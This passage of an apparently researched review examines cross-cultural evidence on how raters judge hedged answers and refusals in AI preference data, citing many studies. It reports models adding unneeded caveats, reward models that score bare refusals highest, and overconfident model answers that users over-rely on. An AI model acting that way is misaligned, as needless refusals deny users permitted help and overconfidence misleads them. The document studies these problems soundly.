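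Movva and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder on each dataset, so the features differ as well. To compare datasets on the same features, they wrote a common list, including expressions of uncertainty and answers that depend on context, and had GPT-5 mini mark 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. Preferences in Reddit and LMArena were often the opposite of those in HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment. For example, flippant jokes made an answer more likely to be preferred in Reddit and LMArena but less likely in HH-RLHF. Each feature has the same definition across datasets in this comparison, but the raters, prompts, instructions and answers still vary. The researchers attribute the differences to context and make no claim about culture.

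Win-rate effects can be misleading even within a single dataset. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability lost 34 points, although 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The examples suggest that raters were probably rejecting irrelevant advice rather than showing hostility to the environment. A user who asked for elegant outfits for a formal event was told to rent or buy second-hand, and a beginner who wanted to build a website got advice about renewable-energy hosting.

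Hedges could be unpopular for the same reason. If models tend to add caveats where nobody needs them, raters will reject the hedged answers, and a reward model may learn to penalise caveats even on questions about drug interactions. Hedged answers can also have other faults, since PRISM's answers came from 21 models of varying quality and a weak model that says it is uncertain may write a worse answer in other ways too. The regression adjusts only for length, so the estimated effect of hedging would include some of the effect of those faults. Movva and colleagues say that the effects they report are correlations and may not be causal.

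### What each dataset can measure

PRISM and Community Alignment can measure quite different preferences, even though raters for both were told to start conversations about values. In PRISM, one answer to a question about abortion may give information while another is a refusal to discuss it. In Community Alignment, all the answers usually address the question, but they may differ in whether they recommend luxury or thrift, or practical steps or a change of mindset.

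The likely reason is how the researchers produced the answers. PRISM drew them independently from 21 models, whose developers had set different limits on what the models could discuss. If one model refuses a question and three answer it, the rater's choice gives some evidence of how they view refusals. Community Alignment asked a single model to write answers expressing diverse values, and a model that writes the first of these will normally write the others too. None of the 31 named features in Community Alignment concerns refusing a request. Its labels can therefore reveal very little about whether raters mind refusals, however many Brazilians and Italians took part.

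A short list of features could miss rare refusals. When Movva and colleagues allowed 128 features instead of 32, the number of distinct, well-described features in Community Alignment rose from 24 to 72. But even with a longer list, a preference that depends on a handful of pairs would be nearly impossible to compare across five countries.

Answers from one model can be better training data than answers from 21. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model could learn to favour particular values, such as traditional or secular ones, from PRISM's prompts. They had an AI judge pick whichever answer expressed the chosen value more, then fine-tuned models on those picks. With PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, the fine-tuned models expressed the value more than the model before fine-tuning in only about half of comparisons, the rate expected by chance. With deliberately diverse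 answers to the same prompts, all written by a single model, they did so in 70% to 90%. The judge followed the same rule in both cases, so the failure came from the answers. The 21 models' answers differed in whether they discussed a topic, but those that did expressed much the same values.

These datasets make it hard to compare how raters in different countries judge refusals. PRISM contains plenty of refusals, but few of its raters come from any one country in most cases. Community Alignment has many raters in five countries but hardly any refusals, though it does have enough "it depends" answers to compare.

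### Group differences in Community Alignment

Movva and colleagues tested whether the effect of each feature in Community Alignment varied with raters' country, age, gender, education or politics. They used the likelihood-ratio test described in the previous section, with a significance threshold of about 0.0016 (the usual 0.05 divided by the number of features).

Five features varied by country. The strongest result was for answers that replied to a request for a draft in loose prose instead of an outline or template (p = 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁰). Answers that promoted traditional, cautious choices and respect for authority came next (p = 2.8 × 10⁻⁶). The other three features were gradual preparation before acting, environmental sustainability, and emphasis on technology. The "it depends" hedge is not listed for country or any of the other four groupings.

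The result for cautious choices is the closest thing here to a cultural difference in rule-following. It concerns what an answer recommends rather than how it is worded, so "Obey the drinking age" counts as cautious even though it contains no hedge. Across all raters, such answers gained 17 points. The published list of group differences gives only p-values, so readers can't tell which countries liked these answers more, or by how much. Caution isn't listed among the features that varied with raters' politics, which makes it less likely that the country difference merely reflects a different mix of left and right.

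The p-value probably overstates the evidence, because the test treats labels from the same rater as independent. With 11 relevant labels per rater and the correlation of 0.1 assumed in the previous section, that dependence would halve the effective number of labels. If the test compared all five countries, the p-value would then rise from 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ to about 0.004, which is above the paper's threshold. The result is still worth taking seriously, but the analysis needs to be repeated with a model that includes individual raters.

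About two-thirds of Community Alignment's comparisons are in French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi, but Movva and colleagues removed non-English prompts so that they could check the features themselves. They don't say how many raters from each country remained, so it is also unclear which countries the test compares. Americans presumably supplied much of the remaining data. Many Indian raters may have remained too, since half of the Indian participants in Zhang and colleagues' separate YouGov survey chose to take it in English. French, Italian and Brazilian raters would remain only if they wrote in English, and those who did may be unusual in their own countries. A "country" effect in these data may therefore largely reflect differences between Americans and English-speaking Indians.

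A rough calculation indicates how much a developer should read into the hedge's absence from the list. If a third of the comparisons survived, about 79,000 would remain, and around 9,500 of those would pair an "it depends" answer with a definite one. If these were split evenly between two countries and their effective number halved as before, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 6 percentage points in how often raters chose the hedge. A difference of 53% versus 47% would probably have shown up, but a smaller one could easily have been missed, as could a larger one if one country supplied most of the labels.

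Individual raters seem to differ even though the groups don't visibly differ. Movva and colleagues estimated how much each feature's effect varied from rater to rater. Raters disagreed most over prose versus bulleted lists. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. The "it depends" hedge was among neither the five most divisive features nor the five least divisive, so reactions to it varied moderately. Since its average effect is close to zero, that spread implies that many raters like such answers and many others in the same countries don't.

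Movva and colleagues expect their method to work in other languages if the embedding and naming models handle them well, and they note that some preferences may be specific to a language or culture. Community Alignment is public, so other researchers could run the same tests on the French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi comparisons that this analysis left out.

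## Hedged answers across languages and cultures

Raters in several public datasets tend to reject answers that express doubt, but nearly all of that evidence is in English. Whether raters in Osaka or Munich would do the same depends on how much doubt they read into a hedge, and then on whether that doubt makes them like the answer more or less. Psychologists and linguists have studied the first question for decades, mostly without chatbots, but there is much less evidence on the second.

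### How people read "very likely"

Some of the broadest evidence on how people read hedges comes from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gives each hedge in its reports a fixed range of probabilities. "Likely" means more than 66%, and "very likely" more than 90%.

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a study that Budescu and three colleagues published in 2014. Almost 11,000 people, in 25 samples and 17 languages, read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability each sentence was meant to convey. In every sample, people's estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

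FERN's news report *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* describes a study that tested how readers interpret four probability phrases. Some participants saw only the words in each sentence, with the IPCC's table of ranges available separately, and 19% of their estimates for "very likely" matched the intended range. Others saw the range inside the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", and 37% of their estimates matched. Across all four phrases, 27% of the first group's estimates matched, compared with 40% of the second group's.

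It is reasonable to read "very likely" as 85%. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a systematic review, found that people's estimates for the phrase averaged 84%, with wide variation between and within studies. Budescu argues that the ranges the IPCC assigns to such phrases are too extreme for ordinary usage. He and colleagues derived new ranges from American participants' everyday estimates. About 40% of British and Australian readings matched the new ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's.

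Adding the numbers also made readings more similar across languages. A developer could do the same in a preference study by showing some raters "very likely" and others "very likely (about 90%)". If a gap in preferences between two countries shrank when raters saw the number, part of the gap probably came from how they read the phrase.

### "Likely" in China and the United Kingdom

Harris, Corner and colleagues (2013), in *Lost in translation?*, asked people in Britain and China to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of the IPCC's seven phrases. Their first study compared 110 psychology students in London with 84 in the Chinese province of Shandong. The second compared 80 people in a London park with 105 in a park in Jinan, Shandong's capital. Chinese participants read the phrases from the IPCC's Chinese report, with one correction.

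The median Chinese estimate for "very likely" was 70% in both studies. For "likely", which the IPCC translates as *kěnéng*, the median was 50%, the same as for "about as likely as not". British estimates were generally further from 50%. Among students, the average distance from 50% was 32 points in the UK and 20 in China. Among people surveyed in parks, it was 24 and 19, a gap that was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, gender and education.

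The correction was to the word "unlikely", which the IPCC had translated with a phrase that means "impossible". 51% of the Chinese students gave that phrase a probability of zero. A developer who translates hedged answers for raters in another country could make the same mistake and then report that those raters dislike hedges.

Even apart from that error, Harris and colleagues could not separate translation from culture. They cite earlier research in which Chinese participants used *kěnéng* for probabilities from 20% to 95%, so the word may have a broader meaning than "likely". Among students, Chinese estimates varied more than British ones, but among participants in the parks, British estimates varied more for the low-probability phrases. One Londoner planned to give "exceptionally unlikely" a high number because "exceptionally" sounded positive.

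People within each country also disagreed widely. Only 37% of the British students and 6% of the Chinese students put the seven phrases in the order the IPCC intended.

### How often writers hedge

Linguists have compared how often writers hedge in different languages, usually by counting words such as "might" and "perhaps" in similar texts. The results depend heavily on the kind of text.

Kranich (2011) compared English and German popular science articles in *To hedge or not to hedge*. The English articles used markers of uncertainty much more often, especially markers of possibility such as "maybe". German writers tended to use markers of high probability, such as "probably". German translations of English articles fell in between, so a translated answer may contain more hedging than a German reader would expect from a German author.

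Studies of English and Chinese disagree about which group hedges more:

| Study | Texts compared | Hedges by native English speakers | Hedges by native Chinese speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Correlated metadiscourse and metacognition in writing research articles* | Research articles | 198 per 10,000 words | 166 in English, 71 in Chinese |
| *Bridging corpus diagnostics and EAP pedagogy* | Academic speech in English, verbs only | 38 per 10,000 words | 36 |
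| *A corpus-based comparison of stance markers in materials science research article abstracts* | Abstracts | 70 per 10,000 words | 97 |

In the first row, Chinese authors hedged more than twice as often in English as in Chinese, which is hard to explain by a fixed national attitude to doubt. The conventions of the language and its journals seem to matter a great deal. In the third row, the difference between the two groups of authors runs the other way, but it was small compared with the variation among abstracts. The studies counted different words, so only comparisons within a row are safe.

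Hedges can also serve different purposes. *We may conclude that*, a study of the conclusions of research articles, found that English writers used more hedges to draw inferences or soften results, while Chinese writers used them mainly to show politeness, humility and deference. A reader who recognises a hedge as politeness has little reason to doubt the claim because of it.

If speakers often hedge out of politeness, a hedge could become a weaker warning that a claim is wrong. Suppose speakers of two languages are right in 80 of every 100 claims. In the first language, they hedge 10% of their correct claims and 60% of their wrong ones, so 8 of the 20 hedged claims are correct, or 40%. In the second, they hedge 50% of correct claims and 80% of wrong ones, so 40 of the 56 hedged claims are correct, or 71%. Listeners in the second language would be sensible to take a hedge less seriously as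 a warning, even if they cared just as much about accuracy.

The figures are invented, and academic articles are weak evidence of how people read chatbots. Researchers have to test readers directly to see whether people interpret hedges differently in different languages.

### Reliance on hedged answers in four languages

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) studied how models hedge and how people respond. They first gave three models the same 7,494 multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. The prompt included ten sample answers, half expressing certainty and half doubt, so that the models would express their confidence in words. Three native or advanced speakers of each language then rated how certain GPT-4o's phrases sounded, and the researchers sorted the phrases into weakeners, strengtheners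 and a moderate category.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, used weakeners in 59% of its Japanese answers, but in about 4% of its English answers and 9% of its French ones. Strengtheners appeared in 42% of its English answers, 53% of its German ones and 80% of its Mandarin ones. These figures exclude answers that didn't follow the requested format, which were 71% of the English answers and 23% of the Japanese ones. They also understate hedging, because phrases like "it is likely" were counted as moderate instead of as weakeners. GPT-4o was asked to express its confidence, so the figures don't show how often current models hedge unprompted.

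For the reliance test, the team recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese, all of whom reported advanced proficiency or better. They left out Mandarin because the models produced too few weakeners in it. Participants did the same task Zhou and colleagues had used, deciding from an answer's opening words whether to rely on it. Each participant saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. In each language, the openings were 5 weakeners, 15 moderate phrases, 5 strengtheners and 5 plain statements.

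The same people answered in both languages, so their age, education or general trust in AI is unlikely to explain a difference. Participants relied more on Japanese answers than on English ones whenever the answer contained a marker of confidence, including a weakener. Reliance on weak and moderate phrases in French and German did not differ significantly from English. Participants relied slightly less on plain statements in French and German than in English, and less on strengtheners in German.

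Rathi and colleagues plot the rates for hedges and give exact figures only for strengtheners. They multiply these by the share of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong, to estimate how often someone would rely on a confident mistake:

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on strengtheners | 66.34% | 54.54% | 61.90% | 78.91% |
| Strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11.26% | 15.97% | 15.42% | 14.85% |
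| Estimated reliance on a confident mistake | 7.47% | 8.71% | 9.55% | 11.72% |

The last row assumes that people would rely on answers to exam questions as often as they did on geography trivia. The English figure also averages all three bilingual groups, so the 13-point gap between English and Japanese is partly a difference between groups of people. In the earlier American study by Zhou and colleagues, participants relied on strengtheners nearly 90% of the time, which suggests that the sample and setting can matter as much as the language.

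Rathi and colleagues conclude that people discount hedges more in Japanese, which is plausible and fits linguistic research they cite in which Japanese speakers hedge routinely. But participants also relied more on strengtheners in Japanese. If reliance on hedges and strengtheners rose by the same amount, a hedge would still reduce reliance as much as it does in English. A narrower gap between the two in Japanese would be stronger evidence, but the paper doesn't report a test for it.

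The Japanese and English phrases may also differ in strength. The paper describes the English hedges as translated counterparts of the Japanese ones, but the team chose each language's phrases from the models' output in that language. GPT-4o's most common Japanese weakeners include *da to omou*, "I think it is", while the English list is mostly "it could be" and "it might be". People might well rely more on "I think it is" than on "it could be" or "it might be" in any language.

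Speakers of different languages also rated similar phrases differently. French and German speakers rated their equivalents of "I think it is" as moderate, while Japanese speakers rated theirs as a weakener. English speakers rated "it is likely" as moderate, but German speakers rated the usual equivalent, *wahrscheinlich*, as a weakener. Mandarin speakers also rated a phrase with *kěnéng* as a weakener, which is consistent with the low estimates in the study by Harris and colleagues. These contrasts are suggestive at best, because only three people rated the phrases in each language and their agreement was only fair to moderate.

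### From reading a hedge to preferring an answer

Suppose two answers are identical except that one contains a hedge. A simple way to combine the two steps is

reward of hedged answer − reward of plain answer = a(h − p) + s.

Here h and p are how likely the hedged and plain answers seem to be correct, as percentages. The weight a is how much each percentage point adds to a rater's liking for an answer. The term s is how much the rater likes or dislikes the hedge for other reasons, perhaps because it sounds polite or evasive. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the result into the probability that the rater chooses the hedged answer.

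In this invented example, every group reads the plain answer as 95% certain and gives each point of confidence a weight of 0.02:

| Group | Reads hedged answer as | Liking for the hedge itself (s) | Reward gap | Chooses hedged answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 0 | −0.2 | 45% |
| B | 70% | 0 | −0.5 | 38% |
| C | 70% | 0.3 | −0.2 | 45% |

Groups A and B have the same tastes but produce different labels because they read the hedge differently. Groups A and C produce the same labels despite differing in both reading and taste. Since we can't separate reading from taste using preference labels alone, raters in two countries may choose hedges equally often and still view them differently.

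The weight a can also be negative. A rater who knows that an answer is wrong may prefer the version that admits doubt, but the same hedge may annoy a rater who knows that the answer is right. If raters in one country know more about a topic, their labels could differ for that reason alone.

Relying on an answer is different from preferring it. In another part of their study, Zhou and colleagues had participants play a game in which they gained one point for relying on a correct answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer and got nothing for looking the answer up. If an answer has a probability q of being correct, relying on it earns 2q − 1 points on average, so a player should look it up whenever q is below 50%. A player who looks up a doubtful answer because it is hedged has benefited from the hedge, and might well prefer that answer to a confident one.

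Someone may also rely on "It's Nouakchott" while finding it brusque, or rely on a hedged answer in Japanese without noticing the hedge. Reliance also depends on how easy the answer is to check and on past experience with the assistant, neither of which is captured by a preference label for a single pair of answers. In the game, players who saw a few confident mistakes early on still scored lower after the assistant's wording had become reliable.

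The higher reliance on hedged Japanese answers is therefore evidence about the first step. It gives some reason to expect Japanese raters to penalise hedges less if they read them as weaker signs of doubt, but how much they like or dislike the hedge itself could make their labels more or less favourable.

### Studies that come close to a direct test

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have directly tested whether preferences for hedged AI answers differ by country or language. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) states that few studies have directly compared what people want from AI across cultures, and that most of the evidence concerns attitudes and trust.

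The same change in a chatbot's style can have opposite effects in different countries. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports a ten-country experiment in which more humanlike cues increased trust and willingness to use the AI again among Brazilian participants but reduced both among Japanese participants. A phrase like "I think" might make a chatbot seem more human, but the experiment concerned humanlike design in general, so it doesn't establish what effect a hedge would have.

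*Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (2025) measured preferences between ordinary harmful answers and versions rewritten to reduce the risk. Participants whose first language was South Asian were 50% less likely than native English speakers to prefer the safer version, and those with a Latin-based first language were 30% less likely. Neither location nor language had a statistically significant effect overall. Because the estimated gaps are large, the lack of significance may reflect a small sample as much as any real similarity between groups. Rewriting an answer to make it safer also changes it far more than adding a hedge does.

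*Who and What?* (2026) examined hedges more directly, but in texts that people rated for qualities such as hatefulness. It found that the relation between the number of hedges in a text and its rating varied with the rater's education. Another apparent group difference, involving Hindu raters and non-standard words, was due to the texts those raters happened to receive.

### An experiment that would settle the question

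Researchers could write a short answer to each of a few hundred factual questions, making some answers correct and others wrong. Native speakers would then write two versions of every answer in each language, one plain and one hedged, with otherwise identical wording. English, German, Japanese and Mandarin would be good choices because earlier research gives some reason to expect differences among them.

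The hedges should come in two versions. A literal version would translate the same phrases into every language, so "likely" would become *kěnéng* in Mandarin. A matched version would use phrases that readers of each language take to mean about the same probability, such as 75%. Each version needs several phrases, because a result from only one could be peculiar to that phrase.

One group of native raters would choose the answer they prefer. A second group would judge how likely each answer seems to be correct, so that thinking about probabilities doesn't influence the preferences. The second group would also judge the plain answers, because bilingual participants relied on these less in French and German than in English. Habits in using number scales could distort the estimates, so these raters should also say which of two phrases sounds more certain. A third question would measure reliance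 by asking whether they would look the answer up.

The choices between hedged and plain answers would then point to different explanations:

| Literal hedges | Matched hedges | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Groups differ | Groups agree | They read the phrase differently |
| Groups differ | Groups differ | They differ in how much they like expressed doubt, and perhaps also in how they read it |
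| Groups agree | Groups differ | Differences in reading and liking cancel out |
| Groups agree | Groups agree | Any difference is too small for the study to detect |

Detecting a difference of 10 percentage points with one version of the hedge takes 56 raters per language, each judging 20 pairs, according to the earlier sample-size calculation. Showing that a gap of that size disappears with matched hedges takes twice as many, or 112 raters per language for each version. If each rater sees only one version, the two versions together need 224 raters per language, plus those who judge meaning.

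If all the Japanese answers went to people in Japan, the effects of language and country still couldn't be separated. Having native English speakers in several countries rate the same English answers would show how much country matters when the language is constant. Using bilingual raters, as in the reliance study, would show how much language matters for the same person. Advice that depends on a user's circumstances and neutrality on contested questions would each need separate pairs of answers.

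A survey of this kind is practical. In the YouGov survey by Zhang and colleagues, people chose among answers in their local languages, though the answers differed in the values they expressed and not in hedging. Preferences varied substantially within each country, so a study of hedges should report the spread among individual raters alongside each country's average.

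## Refusals: who accepts them and who objects

A rater may prefer an answer to a refusal because she thinks the request was harmless and the model had no reason to decline. Or she may agree that the request was harmful but dislike how the model declined, perhaps with a curt "I can't help with that". Her preference label is the same in both cases.

Researchers have compared judgements of harm across many countries, but studies of how people react to different kinds of refusal have mostly used participants in the United States.

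### Do cultures differ on what is harmful?

The broadest evidence comes from eight datasets that Saakyan and colleagues found among 1,062 candidate records. For each dataset, they fitted a model with random effects for raters and items. They then added the raters' age, gender and (where available) ethnicity, and finally their cultural zone. They used a likelihood-ratio test to check whether zone improved the predictions beyond demographics.

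| Dataset | What raters judged | Raters | p-value for zone | Reduction in variance between raters | Items unsafe to one quadrant only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | Safety of generated images | 636 | 0.581 | None | 13.9% |
| CulturalFrames | Stereotypes in generated images | 379 | <0.001 | 18.5% | Not calculated |
| PRISM | Safety of their own chatbot conversation | 1,303 | 0.012 | 1.1% | Not calculated |
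| DICES-990 | Safety of chatbot conversations | 119 | 0.005 | 6.5% | 13.1% |
| NLPositionality | Hate speech | 505 | 0.271 | 2.1% | 11.1% (1 of 9) |
| D3 | Offensiveness of online comments | 4,309 | <0.001 | 4.8% | 10.9% |
| CREHate | Hatefulness of online posts | 1,039 | 0.008 | 1.1% | 11.1% |
| Severity | Severity of harmful topics | 1,416 | <0.001 | 3.2% | 3.0% |

Zone significantly improved the predictions in six of the eight datasets, but it explained little of the difference between individual raters. Some raters call far more things harmful than others, and zone reduced this variance by only 4.6% on average. That average depends heavily on CulturalFrames, where raters from each culture judged their own set of images, and the median reduction is 2.7%.

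If a 4.6% reduction came from two groups of equal size, their average strictness would differ by about 0.43 standard deviations. A random rater from the more lenient group would still be stricter than one from the other group about 38% of the time.

Saakyan and colleagues then asked how often such differences would change a verdict. They sorted countries into four quadrants using two scales from the World Values Survey. One scale runs from traditional values, such as respect for religion and authority, to secular ones. The other runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values. They called an item culturally sensitive if people in exactly one quadrant would probably find it unsafe.

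To calculate this, they estimated the probability H that more than half of the people in a quadrant would call the item unsafe. If k of n raters from the quadrant did so, H comes from a Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution. For quadrants q, r and s, the score for q is

S_q = H_q × (1 − H_r) × (1 − H_s),

with another factor if the item has raters from the fourth quadrant. An item is culturally sensitive if S is above 0.5 for one quadrant. For example, all five raters from the traditional, self-expressive quadrant found a comment attacking the Roman Catholic Church offensive, while none of the eight from the secular, self-expressive quadrant did. H is 0.984 for the first of these quadrants and 0.002 for the second, so S is about 0.98.

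Saakyan and colleagues found that, on average, 10.5% of the items in a dataset were culturally sensitive, or 3.4% with a stricter threshold of 0.7. They conclude that about 10% of unsafe items could go unnoticed without diverse raters, but the 10.5% is a share of all items, including safe ones.

Some items would also meet the definition by chance. Suppose opinion on an item is split 50:50 in each of two quadrants, and three people from each quadrant rate it. The item has a 22% chance of counting as culturally sensitive even though the quadrants don't differ. With more raters, the chance approaches 31%. The stricter threshold lowers these figures to about 3% and 10%. D3 probably contains many evenly split items, since its creators selected half of the comments as likely to cause disagreement.

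The results for DICES-990 are harder to attribute to chance. This dataset (Diversity In Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety) contains 990 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot. About 52 raters from the United States and India judged each conversation. Of the 130 culturally sensitive conversations, only the Indian raters, who represent the traditional, survival-oriented quadrant, judged 107 unsafe, and only the American raters judged the other 23 unsafe. If the two countries had the same standards, these counts should have been roughly equal.

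This is good evidence that the Indian raters in DICES-990 were stricter, but weaker evidence that people in India are stricter in general. The average rater judged more than 400 conversations, so a few very strict people could have affected many verdicts. All the Indian raters also belonged to one ethnic group, so the counts can't separate the effect of country from that of ethnicity. In PRISM, which has raters from many more countries, the four quadrants did not predict safety ratings, although the finer cultural zones did.

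A smaller study suggests that raters may also disagree about when a chatbot should leave a question to a professional. In *DIASAFETY-CC*, Ajayi, Arcan and Buitelaar had three volunteers from Nigeria and three from India re-rate 1,095 short exchanges from an existing dataset. For 88% of the exchanges, at least half of the six raters chose "unsafe", compared with 46% labeled unsafe in the original dataset. In the category for advice that only a professional should give, the figure rose from 36% to 81%.

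Someone who thinks only a doctor should answer a medical question may well want a chatbot to decline to answer. But six people can't represent two countries, and four of them lived outside their country of birth. The original labels for professional advice came from a classifier that people had only spot-checked, so the gap could reflect the switch from a classifier to human raters as much as any cultural difference.

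Language models can't yet replace raters from different cultures. Saakyan and colleagues tested four fairly small models on predicting each quadrant's verdict. On D3, the only dataset in this test with all four quadrants, the models did not consistently beat simply labelling every item unsafe. Two models trained to tell culturally sensitive items from unanimously safe ones scored 0.71 and 0.72 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed items and false alarms, but labelling every item sensitive would have scored 0.67. A developer might use such a model to choose which items to show to a more diverse pool, but it would miss many sensitive items.

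### Moral values behind the differences

D3 comes from a study that also examined the reasons for the differences. For *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions. Each participant rated the offensiveness of 40 social media comments in English and filled in a questionnaire on six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity.

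Participants from different regions differed in how offensive they found the comments, even after the researchers adjusted for age, gender and socio-economic status. These differences remained whether or not participants had received a definition of "offensive", so unclear instructions are unlikely to explain all of them.

Concerns about care and purity partly accounted for the regional differences, which statisticians call mediation. For example, if people in one region care more about purity, and people who care more about purity take offence more easily, purity can explain part of the region's higher ratings. The study measured values and ratings in the same people without changing either, so it can't prove that the values caused the ratings. Davani and colleagues did not single out authority, the concern closest to rule-following.

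Participants' own moral concerns mattered more than the average concerns in their country. This fits the small effect of cultural zone in the same data, and suggests that a developer could learn more from a short values questionnaire than from recording only each rater's country. All participants were highly proficient in English, so the study provides little evidence about people who would use a chatbot only in another language.

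### From perceived harm to a choice between answers

None of these studies shows how often raters would choose a refusal. Let h be the share of raters in a group who think a request is harmful. Let a be the share of those raters who would choose the refusal, and b the share of the other raters who would. Then

share choosing the refusal = ha + (1 − h)b.

Suppose 60% of raters in Group A and 40% in Group B see harm in a request, and in both groups 10% of those who see no harm still choose the refusal. In Group A, only half of those who see harm choose the refusal, because the rest would rather receive safe general information. In Group B, 80% of those who see harm choose it. Overall, 38% of Group B chooses the refusal, compared with 34% of Group A, even though fewer raters in Group B see harm.

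Even if a and b are the same in both groups, a difference in perceived harm produces a smaller difference in labels. With a at 50% and b at 10%, raising h from 60% to 70% increases the share choosing the refusal by only four percentage points. Detecting that gap would take about 2,250 independent labels per group, compared with 384 for a gap between 40% and 50%.

Whether a rater prefers a refusal also depends on the other answer. She may prefer a refusal to detailed instructions for hurting someone, but prefer partial compliance to the same refusal. To predict her labels, a developer needs to know how she feels about different ways of declining.

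### How people judge different ways of declining

Zheng and colleagues tested this with 480 participants in the United States. Each person read eight innocent-sounding questions, half with a harmless motive and half with a harmful one. For instance, the participant might want classic jokes for a coffee-table book, or to offend particular groups of people. The participant then saw a prewritten full answer or one of four kinds of refusal, and rated it from 1 to 7.

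The next table gives average ratings, worked out by adding up the terms in the paper's regressions:

| Form of answer | Ethically appropriate, harmless motive | Ethically appropriate, harmful motive | Satisfaction, harmless motive | Satisfaction, harmful motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 6.1 | 5.8 | 5.7 | 5.4 |
| Partial compliance | 5.5 | 5.2 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Explained refusal | 4.2 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
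| Redirecting refusal | 4.1 | 4.4 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Bare refusal | 3.1 | 4.1 | 1.7 | 2.4 |

Participants rated a bare refusal about one point more appropriate when they knew the user meant harm, but they still rated it well below partial compliance and a full answer.

In the study by Zheng and colleagues, a harmful motive made full answers and partial compliance seem less appropriate and the other three forms more appropriate. The average across all answers hides these opposite shifts, and the researchers' conclusion that motive hardly affects people's perceptions is true only of that average. They also report that participants with harmful motives reacted more negatively to refusals. But when their regression's separate term for whether the response suited the motive is included, satisfaction with the three open forms of refusal is higher when the motive is harmful.

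Participants may have rated partial compliance highly partly because they didn't notice what was missing. These vague answers gave no sign that the model was declining, and participants thought they fulfilled the request almost as well as a full answer, scoring them 1.3 points lower, compared with 4.2 points lower for a bare refusal. Participants also rated partial compliance slightly more transparent than a refusal that gave its reason (4.41 against 4.25).

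The participants also played the user, and the questions sounded harmless without the stated motive. A rater comparing replies to an openly dangerous request might be less tolerant of a full answer. Zheng and colleagues did not balance the sample demographically and warn that the results may not apply to other cultures or age groups.

The team also scored similar answers with five reward models and with GPT-4o as a judge. These models often ranked partial compliance below every other form of refusal, and several scored bare refusals highest when the user's motive was harmful. A developer who uses one of these models instead of human raters could therefore train a chatbot to refuse in the way participants liked least.

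Li and colleagues, who classified the refusals of 16 models, point out that appealing to ethics shifts the blame for a refusal onto the user. A user who sees nothing wrong with her request may feel accused. If people in two countries disagree about whether a question is harmful, those who think it harmless may object to both the refusal and its tone.

People may also differ in the role they expect a chatbot to play. *Beyond Compliance* (2026), a study of 22 creative writers, treats acceptance as a matter of degree, from wanting to get round a refusal to being willing to reflect on it. Acceptance depended on the situation, the tone and how the writer saw the AI's role. A novelist who sees a chatbot as a tool might reject a refusal that another, who sees it as a colleague, accepts as advice. The sample is too small to show how common either view is, but the study suggests questions for pilot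 interviews with raters from different countries.

### Refusals when the model doesn't know

The effect of a refusal is easier to isolate when the question is harmless. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed each of 599 US participants 18 answers, some correct and some false, to general questions about subjects such as health, law and geography. Participants also saw zero, two or four refusals, depending on their group. Half of the groups that saw refusals read only "I'm unable to answer that question", while the others also read that the AI had found too little or conflicting information.

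Participants rated false answers as less accurate than correct ones but were still more satisfied with false answers than with refusals. This preference can therefore reward a model for guessing even when raters suspect the answer is wrong.

Explaining refusals helped when they were rare. When two of the 18 answers were refusals, an explanation raised average satisfaction with a refusal from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When four were refusals, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not statistically significant. A preference label for a single pair of answers can't capture this effect, because a rater who accepts one explained refusal may tire of them after several.

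The researchers also measured need for cognitive closure, the desire for definite answers and dislike of ambiguity. People with a strong need for closure did not penalise refusals more than people with a low need. The satisfaction gap between answers and refusals was 1.93 points in the high-need group and 1.96 in the low-need group. However, unexplained refusals scored close to the minimum of 1, which left little room for anyone to rate them lower.

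Need for closure did affect how people rated the system as a whole. People with a high need for closure rated a system that never refused 0.41 points above the systems that did, while the ratings of people with a low or average need did not differ significantly. Those with a high need were also worse at telling correct answers from false ones. Raters with this trait might therefore label individual answers much as other raters do, yet favour a different chatbot from them after using it for a while.

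These refusals expressed ignorance, so the results may not apply to refusals on moral or legal grounds. The study also compared people within one country, so it can't show whether countries differ in need for closure or whether such a difference would appear in preference labels.

### What voters and users do after a refusal

Votes and conversation logs from public chatbot sites record what people did without a researcher assigning them a role. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, summarises an analysis by Pasch (2025) of about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena. Ordinary answers won 36% of the time, while refusals on ethical grounds won 8%. The site allows ties, which is presumably why ordinary answers won less than half the time.

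The size of the drop is consistent with the heavy penalty for refusals on LMArena described earlier. But Pasch did not adjust for differences between the prompts that lead to refusals and other prompts. Someone who asks for a violent story may be especially likely to vote against a refusal, so a change in the mix of users could alter the win rate even if no individual changed their mind.

Kireyev held the prompt nearly constant in a different way. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request once and answer an almost identical one another time. He compared how often users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer, using English conversations in which 15 models received potentially risky requests. He adjusted for the content of the prompts and their estimated risk.

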